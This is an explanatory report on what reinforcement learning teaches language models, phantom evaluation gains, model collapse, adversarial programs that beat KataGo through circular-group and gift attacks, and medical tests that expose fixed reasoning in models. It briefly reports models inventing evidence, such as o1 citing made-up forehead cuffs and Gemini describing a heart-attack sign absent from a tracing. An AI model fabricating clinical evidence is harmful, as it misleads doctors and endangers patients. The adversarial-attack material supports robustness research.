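Developers now routinely train models for mathematics and programming using reinforcement learning with a verifier. The model samples several answers to a problem, software checks them, and training makes the right ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches new abilities or only strengthens existing ones.

Those who think this training only sharpens existing abilities rely mainly on crossovers. Qu describes a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made models much better on a single try, but the original models often caught up when given enough tries. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a crossover in a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights. Its pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those percentages match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the fall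 may reflect a single problem.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that a method told only whether final answers are right may, in the worst case, need exponentially many checks to improve much on the original model. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right. It will find a complete solution about once in a million tries. Until it does, every answer gets a reward of zero, so training has nothing to reinforce.

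On the other side, Strozzi cites ProRL, work on very long reinforcement learning in which models solved problems that the original models had failed at every number of tries tested. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also found real gains at 128 tries, but only when the original training had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. The original training covers mathematics and programming heavily, which could explain why studies of them mostly find sharpening. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that models learn nothing in ordinary training from problems on which every try fails, but argues that a curriculum can overcome this limit.

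Qu argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model could do beforehand. For example, a model might have to convert a recipe from cups to grams and then scale it for seven guests. If it sometimes gets the whole task right, reinforcement learning can make that success more common. If it can do both steps but never combines them, it needs to learn the combination. If it can't convert cups at all, it must first be trained to do that. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could do every step reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. After a modest number of worked examples of combining steps, reinforcement learning produced large gains. The difference in prior ability accounts for most of the conflicting results, although the steps of real tasks are often harder to list than those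 of artificial ones.

Another approach is to find where training changed the model's choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Reinforcement learning had raised a small Qwen3 model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the original model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's next word fragment wherever the two models' top choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering nine tenths of the gain. Forcing the original model to begin with the trained model's usual opening, "Alright", raised its score to 13.2% on its own.

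The original model could therefore produce most of a solution itself if something steered it at a few points. The simplest version of the sharpening theory failed a direct test, even though this result seems to fit it. Zhang and colleagues made the original model choose its most likely solutions more often, and this gave no consistent gain on AIME. The useful choices were ones that it would rarely have made by itself. With 256 tries, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so at least some of the variety that models lose in reinforcement learning can be kept without giving up accuracy. However, the hybrid needs more computation per try because it runs both models at every step.

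### Phantom gains

Many of these arguments depend on a handful of problems that a model newly solves or no longer solves. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, checked how often such changes appear without any training. They gave Qwen3-8B the same 200 maths problems twice and took one answer per problem each time, at a setting that is supposed to make answers repeatable. The second time, the model solved six problems it had missed before and missed nine it had solved. If the model had been trained between the two tests, the training would have appeared to do more harm than good.

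Most of the changes arose because the server handles many requests at once, which can slightly alter a model's output. In a further check, the researchers sent requests one at a time, and the number of changed verdicts fell from 16 to 4.

Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem. The untrained model failed all 128 tries on 25 of 60 AIME problems, but in a second evaluation it solved 7 of those 25 at least once. A common statistic would count this as a 28% expansion of its abilities. If the model has a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each try, it has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. About a quarter of such problems will therefore look newly learned.

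Xu and colleagues pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model, giving 1,408 tries per problem, and tested whether each problem's success rate rose after training by more than chance would explain. When they applied the test to the untrained model, it showed no gains. They then compared several kinds of self-training with training on a stronger model's solutions. Of the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times, training on the stronger model's solutions raised the success rate on 8 to 11 in each run, while self-training raised it on at most two. On the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, the difference was too small to be conclusive.

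Self-training caused some real losses. The researchers used a set of 1,163 problems that they chose because the model solved them some of the time. With one form of self-training, the model lost 88 problems that it had usually solved before, and with another it lost 106. An untrained model lost about 8. Average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points in the run with 106 losses, so a company that looked only at the average would have missed them.

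The most worrying run used reinforcement learning in which the model's most common answer counted as right. Between two updates, the accuracy of this majority answer rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, and the model's answers agreed with each other more often. Over the same period, the share of its test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%, because the model kept repeating itself. A developer who relied on agreement between answers would have missed this problem. The experiment covered only three rounds of training on one family of models, so it doesn't show that self-training always goes this way.

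### Model collapse

Self-training can also go wrong when no judge is involved and each model learns to imitate the previous model's output. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse, and refitting a bell curve shows how it works.

Start with a bell curve for people's heights. Draw 100 heights from it, calculate their average and variance (a measure of spread), and use these to define a new bell curve. Then draw 100 heights from the new curve and repeat. The average of a sample lies closer to the sample's own points than the true average does, so the variance comes out slightly too small. With $n$ points per round, the expected variance after $t$ rounds is

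$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 points, the expected variance falls by 1% a round, so after 100 rounds it is about 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰). Very tall and very short people disappear first, since a sample of 100 contains few of them and the next curve makes them rarer still. Statisticians can correct the formula to keep the expected variance constant, but most individual chains would still shrink. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a proof that the variance eventually goes to zero, leaving everyone the same height. In a language model, the equivalent would be the loss of rare words, unusual facts and minority opinions.

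The usual reply is that training can keep using the real data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) contrasts replacing the data each round, which makes collapse inevitable, with adding generated data to the real data, which can keep a model stable. In the heights example, if 10 of the 100 points in every round come from real people, the expected variance settles at about 95% of the original instead of falling towards zero. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves for bell curves that any fixed share of real data is enough in the long run, and that the share can shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly. The real points don't need to be labelled as real. The model's estimates take longer to become accurate when the share is small.

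However, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* also cites researchers who argue that accumulating data only delays collapse, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) stresses that the share of real data has to be high enough. The review also lists sources of error that don't arise with a bell curve. A language model may be unable to represent the true distribution, or its training may fail to find the best weights, and each generation can pass these errors on to the next. Proofs about bell curves therefore show that collapse is avoidable in principle, but they don't show how much human writing a developer needs to keep.

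Imitation also differs from the loops above, which select what the model learns from. In each round, Strozzi's model trained only on programs from the previous round, and the average number of different correct programs it found per solved task rose from 2.8 to 4.1. The verifier kept errors from building up, at least over two rounds, but it didn't prevent a milder kind of narrowing. The trained model still solved fewer tasks than the original when both had 64 tries.

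## KataGo: a self-taught Go program beaten by unfamiliar play

KataGo is a free program that learned the board game Go by playing tens of millions of games against itself. In 2022, when KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program, researchers trained a second program that beat it in 97% of games. The second program plays so badly that human amateurs can beat it. KataGo's developer and the researchers later tried three kinds of repair, and new attacks defeated all three.

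### How self-play works

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. A single stone in the middle has four liberties, so four enemy stones capture it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

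KataGo's neural network mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search uses both to explore how the game might continue, and the number of "visits" measures how much it explores. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 30%, but the search finds that A loses a large group five moves later. KataGo then plays B, and training raises the probability the network gives B in similar positions. Training also adjusts the estimated chance of winning to match who actually won. The improved network then plays the games used for the next round of training.

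KataGo's mid-2022 network had trained on about 57 million games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that it played like a weak professional without search and better than the best humans with more than 128 search visits per move.

The rules of Go give this loop a perfect verifier, but it scores only the games KataGo plays against itself. If a shape rarely appears in those games, the network gets few examples of it. Its evaluation of that shape then depends on transfer from other shapes, and self-play seldom tests whether the transfer works.

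### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors shows why beating one's latest self may not be enough. A player that always chooses rock practises against a copy of itself and learns to choose paper. It then learns scissors to beat paper, and rock to beat scissors. Each version beats the previous one every time, but after three changes the player is back to rock, and at every stage an opponent who knows its habit can win every round.

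A strategy's exploitability measures how much such an opponent can gain:

$$\text{exploitability}(x)=\max_y u(y,x)-v$$

Here $u(y,x)$ is the average result of strategy $y$ against strategy $x$, and $v$ is the result when both sides play perfectly. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, then $v$ is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. Always choosing rock has an exploitability of 1, while choosing each move with probability 1/3 has an exploitability of 0, because no opponent can do better than break even on average. When both players use strategies with an exploitability of 0, they are at a Nash equilibrium, which means neither can gain by changing their own strategy.

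One idealized form of self-play, fictitious play, does reach this strategy. The player chooses the best reply to the average of all its past moves, not just the latest one. If it starts with rock and switches whenever two replies are equally good, it next plays paper twice, scissors three times and rock three times, for a nine-round total of four rocks, two papers and three scissors. An opponent facing that mix could gain at most 1/9 of a point per round. After 99 rounds, that maximum would fall to 1/99.

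This guarantee holds only if the two players' interests are directly opposed and each new reply is the best one available against the whole history. The safe strategy is the average over that history, because the latest reply alone is still easy to beat. KataGo meets the first condition but not the second, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Its network and search only approximate the best moves, and it trains on a moving window of recent games, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*.

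In Go, unlike rock-paper-scissors, neither player hides anything, so perfect play doesn't require random choices. Some researchers also argue that in games like Go, cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rarer as players improve. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found such a cycle that includes a superhuman program.

### Training an opponent

The researchers trained an attacking program with a method they call victim-play. They kept KataGo's weights fixed and had a smaller network, the attacker, play against it, training the attacker only on its own moves. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started with random weights against an early, weak version of KataGo, then faced stronger versions and more search as its win rate rose.

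The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while enemy stones still stood in territory it had practically won. Human players usually agree to remove such stones, but under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, it got no points for that territory. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search but only about 15% when KataGo used eight visits of search. After the researchers gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

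The researchers then trained a second attacker against the patched program. It played about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo played in training, but its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's because KataGo searched heavily in many of those games. The second attacker also beat the unpatched KataGo.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
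| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At the last setting, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

Wang and colleagues put the attacker on a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about the level of a novice. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. Yet the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats that researcher, so the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

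### The misjudged circular groups

The attacker plays poor moves from the start, and KataGo soon has a large lead. The attacker leaves a small group of stones that look lost, and KataGo surrounds them with a ring of its own stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops only one move before the capture. In a game that the researchers analysed in detail, someone with a few months' experience could have saved the ring.

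David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that the network adds up a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information could go round and count the same liberties again, so a group with three liberties might look as safe as one with six or nine. When the researchers broke the ring by changing the colour of a single stone, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, even though the true state of the game barely changed. The ring is therefore part of the cause, although the experiment doesn't prove that KataGo counts liberties twice.

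More search helps less than one might expect, because the search has to reach the capture before KataGo can detect the mistake from the rules. In games against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came about eight moves after its last chance to save the ring, compared with about six in games with much less search. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move in five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

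Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the server, and beat it even when it started with nine extra stones. He also beat Leela Zero, another self-taught program. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves or on one network's weights.

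KataGo's extra training may have made it worse against one kind of attack. Partway through the attacker's training, it won consistently against later versions of KataGo without search, while its win rate against a very early version fell. The early version made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save its stones. This resembles negative transfer, since a stronger player learns not to waste moves and so loses some accidental protection. But the attacker was practising against the later versions by then, so the comparison isn't a fair test of which version was safer overall.

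### Three attempts at repair

The first repair began in December 2022, when Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games from positions with circular groups. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, and it won again with a slightly different circular group. Tseng and colleagues continued the attacks against later versions of KataGo.

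| KataGo version | New attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Circular group | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Circular group | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Circular group | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger circular group | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Larger circular group | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a place where it would need to capture one stone back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, which lets the attacker revive a group that had looked dead. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves the rule forbids. Wu added examples of the gift attack and the latest circular attack to the training in February 2024, but an attack with a larger ring still beat the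 May 2024 version.

The attacker also lost some of its old skill as it adapted. After the extra training in 2023, its win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97% to 56%. KataGo's training had changed which rings worked, so the attacker could not adapt without losing some of its skill with the old ones.

For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker and the rest were ordinary self-play. The final KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against, usually losing only a few percent of games. But the ninth attacker, which it hadn't trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

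The researchers also trained a separate attacker that hadn't taken part in the nine rounds. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The repair therefore protected KataGo against some attacks if it could search enough. The repair also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The original version won 66% of games against the repaired one at 4,096 visits. More rounds might help, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

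The third repair changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, and Wu suspected that this made large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. By their estimate, it reached the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it, but a version with further training won 78%, even when the program used 65,536 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two types of network. Tseng and colleagues describe the combined network as more robust but still vulnerable to circular positions.

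Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, since changing the network didn't remove it. Self-play gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions, because its opponent is equally strong and plays the same way. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because they didn't train a strong Go program without self-play for comparison. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating KataGo during a series of games so that an attacker can't keep repeating the same attack. Updating it between games would require continual learning, which language models also lack.

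The newest network they tested is from May 2024. KataGo's training project released stronger networks in March and April 2026, and the earlier results can't show whether these have the same weakness.

### Does a hostile search tell us about ordinary problems?

Arguably, these failures matter only when someone is looking for them. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the circular groups before. Suppose the outcome depends on such a group in one ordinary game in 10,000, and KataGo loses 97% of those games. It would then lose about 0.01% of its ordinary games because of this weakness. The attacker wins so often because it creates this rare situation in almost every game. Its 97% win rate is therefore a bad estimate of how often KataGo would fail against an unfamiliar opponent who wasn't trying to exploit it.

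Experiments with simple poker games support this objection. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied self-taught players that had to continue after losing some of their actions. In a family of games based on Leduc poker, an adversary that chose which actions to remove had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in the smallest game and 4.8 times in the largest. Damage from a deliberate attack can therefore be a poor guide to damage from an accidental change, and the difference may grow as games become more complex.

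However, Go programs also fail against opponents that weren't built to exploit them. An earlier KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to a program that chose legal moves at random. It probably lost because it passed too early, since the losses stopped under a rule against doing so. The weakness was shallow, because even four visits of search made the network much harder to beat.

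Wang and colleagues also describe a hand-built position in which Black can always win by connecting its groups whenever White threatens to separate them. This is easy for a person, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. Nobody would expect to reach this position in a normal game, but no opponent was exploiting KataGo's mistakes.

Some weaknesses appear in ordinary play. In a "ladder", one of the first tactics that beginners learn, a threatened group runs diagonally across the board, and its fate may depend on a stone on the far side. Go programs often misjudge whether the group will escape, even after thousands of search steps. Wu fixed this by giving KataGo's network the result of a separate ladder calculation. He also added many variations of some complicated openings to the training data, but both fixes required someone to know about the weakness first.

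The attacks therefore provide little evidence of how often KataGo will fail on a new kind of position, but they show that its record against strong players isn't enough to determine this either. For example, a Go teacher who wants to use KataGo to analyse strange beginner games would learn more by checking its evaluations on a sample of those games than from its professional-level results or the attacker's 97% win rate.

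## Altered exam questions: familiar answers to changed problems

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water with three jars. Suppose the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. After several problems like this, people got jars holding 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The long method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 is simpler. Most people who had practised the long method kept using it, while people who hadn't practised it usually found the short one.

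The habit does more damage when the old method no longer works. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the long method gives 42, but 28 − 3 gives the answer. Many practised people got stuck on this problem, though beginners found it easy. This is negative transfer in the strict sense, because the experiment compared people with and without the old knowledge. Psychologists call this fixation the *Einstellung* effect, after a German word for a mental set.

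Language models can also give the original answer to a familiar problem after it has been changed. On medical questions written to exploit this tendency, the best model in a 2025 study scored 52%, while physicians averaged 66%. By January 2026, newer models matched the physicians on those questions, but models of the same generation did badly on a different test that changed the evidence more subtly.

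### Early tests with arithmetic

In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave language models "counterfactual" versions of common tasks, such as addition in base 9. In base 9, the digits stop at 8, so 10 means nine. To add 15 and 16, a person first adds 5 and 6 to get eleven. That is one nine and two ones, so they write 2 and carry 1. The answer is 32, not 31 as in ordinary arithmetic. Models that were nearly perfect at ordinary addition did much worse in base 9, though they still got some answers right.

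People who grew up with base 10 would also make more mistakes in base 9, so a lower score could just reflect a lack of practice. The wrong answers are more informative than the score. A model that answers 31 has probably fallen back on ordinary addition, while one that answers 33 has probably made a slip.

*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, added irrelevant clauses to school maths problems. For example, the task might be to work out how many apples a shop sold if it sold 12 red ones and 15 green ones, four of which were slightly bruised. The bruises don't affect the total, but models often subtracted the four, presumably because the numbers in such problems are usually needed for the answer. Both papers tested models that are now at least two years old, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

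### Medical questions with a tempting wrong answer

The same habit could be dangerous in medicine. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In each question, familiar details suggest a standard response that is wrong in that case. Some questions include a fact that rules out the standard response. Others give a measurement near a familiar danger level but state that the level doesn't apply to the patient. In 53 questions, one option is to look for more information. The questions require only knowledge from early medical training, and at least two of three physicians had to judge each one reasonable for a medical graduate.

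One question in Kim and colleagues' February 2025 preprint is about a man who has spent his whole life on a space station, where his blood pressure is normally about 90/60. He arrives at the emergency department and appears to be sleeping. His pulse is slow, at 40 beats per minute, and his blood pressure is 75/59. The options are to defibrillate him, give him epinephrine, give him norepinephrine, establish an airway, or try to wake him up.

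The right answer is to try to wake the man, because 75/59 is much closer to his normal blood pressure and nobody has checked whether he is just asleep. GPT-4o chose norepinephrine, a common drug for raising blood pressure, which on Earth would be alarmingly low at 75/59. It noted that his normal pressure was low but still treated the reading as possible shock, and it rejected waking him because that might not fix his blood pressure.

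Five physicians took the test online, with a two-hour limit, and averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. Several others scored 20% or lower, about the score expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues also ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days, and estimated each model's confidence from the consistency of its answers. Even the best models were overconfident, so a doctor couldn't have relied on repeating a question to reveal a mistake.

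### Replacing the right answer

Another approach is to keep the patient's case the same and change the answer options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical test set, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for only 68 questions, presumably because one of the remaining options was often still defensible in the others. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

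| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fewer correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% | 61.76% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% | 58.82% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% | 48.53% | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 26 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasoned through the medicine would do equally well on both versions, since the patient hasn't changed. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, came closest to doing so.

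Apart from habit, the altered questions are also harder because they give less help. When the right answer is listed, a test-taker who is unsure can pick the most plausible option. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models averaged 76.9% on medical diagnosis with answer options and 57.0% without them. On one set of skin cases, the average fell from 79.7% to 44.3%. Replacing the right answer removes some of this help, so people would probably do worse too. Bedi and colleagues didn't test people, so we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to language models.

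Models may also simply be reluctant to choose "none". *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found that six models answering questions about videos gave this option almost no probability, and were about as confident when the right answer was missing as when it was present. But the reluctance varies a lot with the material. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), the model GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose "none of the above" for at least 93% of lists of randomly selected wrong options. The figure was 79% for one set of lists with more plausible wrong options, and 17% for lists based on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A model that can reject obviously wrong options may therefore still accept a plausible one.

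### Newer models

Several of the mARC-QA researchers repeated their test with models from 2025 (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026, *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*). Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75.1%, compared with the physicians' earlier average of 66%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, partly because there were only five physicians. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast also did about as well as the physicians. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians had missed, Claude was consistently right on 11 and consistently wrong on 5.

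The newer models clearly made this mistake less often on these questions, but the questions and answers had been public since February 2025. Some of the models may have been trained on them, a possibility that Shidara and colleagues don't discuss. Results on new questions of the same kind would be more convincing.

In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models from late 2025 on new questions that the models had written themselves. The models scored between 85.7% and 91.7% on 300 of these questions, and the researchers found no exact or near matches in public question sets. This is good evidence that the models could handle new medical questions, but not that they could resist a misleading pattern, because the questions weren't designed to contain one.

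A much larger test came to a less encouraging conclusion. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, created 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second description in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the details that distinguish one disease from a similar one, so the right diagnosis changes. The main measure is the bias trap rate:

$$\text{bias trap rate}=\frac{\text{pairs where the model gives the original diagnosis both times}}{\text{pairs where it gets the original case right}}$$

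When the details changed, GPT-5 kept the old diagnosis in 51.9% of the cases it had originally got right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 60.9%. Out of every 100 pairs, GPT-5 got about 54 of the original cases right. In the changed versions of those cases, it kept the old diagnosis in 28, switched to the right one in 16, and gave another wrong answer in 10.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Shidara and colleagues. mARC-QA often adds a fact that settles the answer, such as that the patient has no brain and so can't have bleeding in the brain. In *MedEinst*, a test-taker has to weigh the changed details against many others that still fit the old diagnosis. Chen and colleagues also started from cases in which the two diseases were almost equally likely, so even the unaltered cases were difficult. Four physicians approved 96.1% of a sample of 1,500 pairs, but they were judging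 the quality of the pairs rather than taking the test, so their approval doesn't show how often a doctor would make the same mistake.

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more easily trapped because they have learned the usual patterns better. The evidence for this is weak, because a low trap rate can come from poor diagnosis as well as from flexibility. A model that picked one of the 49 diseases at random would rarely give the same answer twice, so its trap rate would be only about 2%. GPT-5 got both cases right in 15.8% of pairs, more than any other model that Chen and colleagues tested without additional software.

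They also built software that makes a model look for evidence against each possible diagnosis and consult stored cases. With it, Qwen3-32B's trap rate fell from 43.5% to 33.8%, and its accuracy on the original cases rose from 40.3% to 69.5%. Some of this improvement is ordinary test preparation, because the stored cases came from practice on similar pairs.

There is less evidence for models released in 2026. Mercor (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, gave several of them a case that included a heart tracing. In all five runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview described a typical sign of a heart attack that the tracing didn't show, and urged immediate treatment. The model seems to have given a familiar diagnosis despite the evidence, but a single case can't show how common such errors are.

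### Are the questions fair?

Some mARC-QA questions are open to objection. In one, a four-year-old has broken legs after a car crash and a blood pressure of 55/30. He was born without a left arm and has lost his right arm below the elbow. The official answer is to start "maintenance" fluids through a drip, but o1 chose to measure his blood pressure again on his forehead. The model was wrong, and it justified its choice by citing made-up forehead cuffs. But a doctor would normally give this child fluids quickly, not at the slow rate that "maintenance" implies, so the official answer is only the best of several poor options.

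Kim and colleagues checked for flawed questions among the 20 that most of their physicians missed. They argue that if these questions were ambiguous or had wrong official answers, both people and models should answer them inconsistently. But DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine and consistently wrong on eight, and its answers varied on only three.

This argument works better against ambiguity than against wrong official answers, because a model that knew the right answer would consistently be marked wrong if the key was incorrect. The researchers inspected the eight questions and found no systematic flaws, but they had written the questions themselves. The physicians split three to two on 17 of the 20 questions, which could mean that the questions were ambiguous or just that they were hard.

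Even flawless questions of this kind are little help in estimating how often a model will harm a patient because, as with the KataGo attacks, the researchers created rare situations on purpose. Kim and colleagues accept that doctors are unlikely to meet these situations and present the test as a way to find weaknesses. That is a reasonable use for it, but its scores shouldn't be read as clinical error rates.

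### How a familiar pattern outweighs a small cue

Kim and colleagues attribute the errors to the way language models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, so common sequences have a strong influence on it. A very simplified model shows how this can produce a wrong answer even when the system has learned something about the exception. Suppose it estimates the probability that "bleeding in the brain" is the right answer as

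$$P=\sigma(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$$

Here $x_1$ is 1 if the question mentions blood thinners and drowsiness, $x_2$ is 1 if it says that the patient has no brain, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Training on thousands of ordinary questions has raised $w_1$ to 4. If $w_2$ were −10, the total for a question where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 would be −6, and the system would give the impossible diagnosis a probability of about 0.2%. But training changes $w_2$ only on examples where $x_2$ is 1. If such examples are rare, $w_2$ may have reached only −3. The total is then 1, and the probability is 73%.

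Ignoring the rare detail barely raises the training loss, because the detail affects so few examples. The average score on ordinary questions therefore does not show the problem.

Reasoning before answering could help because the model can write down that a patient without a brain can't have bleeding in it. Once that sentence is in the input, the next inference is easy and common. This would explain why the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini fell the least in Bedi and colleagues' test. But on the original mARC-QA test, DeepSeek-R1 scored only two percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't have the same training in reasoning. Reasoning at length evidently isn't enough if the model doesn't notice which detail matters.

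It is also hard to prove that these errors are negative transfer. Luchins could compare practised people with beginners, but a language model that had never learned the usual medical patterns wouldn't know enough medicine to take the test.

### A model that fails the easiest puzzles

It is much easier to see where competence stops in a small model trained from scratch. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained one on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Each training example was a line of symbols that listed the starting board, the number of the tile to move at each step, and a full stop when the puzzle was solved. A conventional program produced the examples by solving a million randomly scrambled boards. The model learned to predict the next symbol, as language models do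 with text.

Bhatia then tested it on 3,000 new random boards. It solved 2,998 of them, almost always with the same moves as the program. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it couldn't have memorised the solutions. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from being solved, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

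Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million random boards would include one about a third of the time. The model had almost certainly never seen a starting board like the ones it failed on.

The model had, however, seen many solutions that passed through nearly solved positions. Those positions came after a long list of moves, but in the test they came at the beginning, where the model had learned to start a long solution. It had apparently learned what usually comes next at each stage of the program's solutions, rather than a general rule for recognising how close a board is to being solved.

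On a board one move from being solved, a player choosing randomly among the legal moves would have a one in three chance of solving it immediately. The trained model was almost certain to miss the winning move. Its training made it worse on this board than a player who knew only which moves were legal, which is close to negative transfer. But an untrained copy of the model would also fail, because it mostly attempts impossible moves.

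People usually learn easy boards before hard ones, so if someone can solve hard boards, we can safely assume that they can solve easy ones. Bhatia's experiment shows that this assumption isn't safe for a model. However, the experiment used a small network with one narrow kind of training, so it doesn't show that frontier models have gaps this extreme.

### Marcus's argument about outliers

In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that such failures are a basic weakness of neural networks. He says the networks can generalize a little but do badly on outliers, cases far from their training examples. He reached this view in the 1990s through experiments with small three-layer networks, and thinks it still holds for today's much larger ones.

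He blames the "localism" of training, in which each weight learns only from the examples that affect it. Suppose a simple network learns to copy binary numbers but practises only on even ones, which always end in 0. The weights that control the last digit learn to produce 0. The network then copies 1010 correctly but turns 1011 into 1010. A person would probably see that the rule is to copy every digit.

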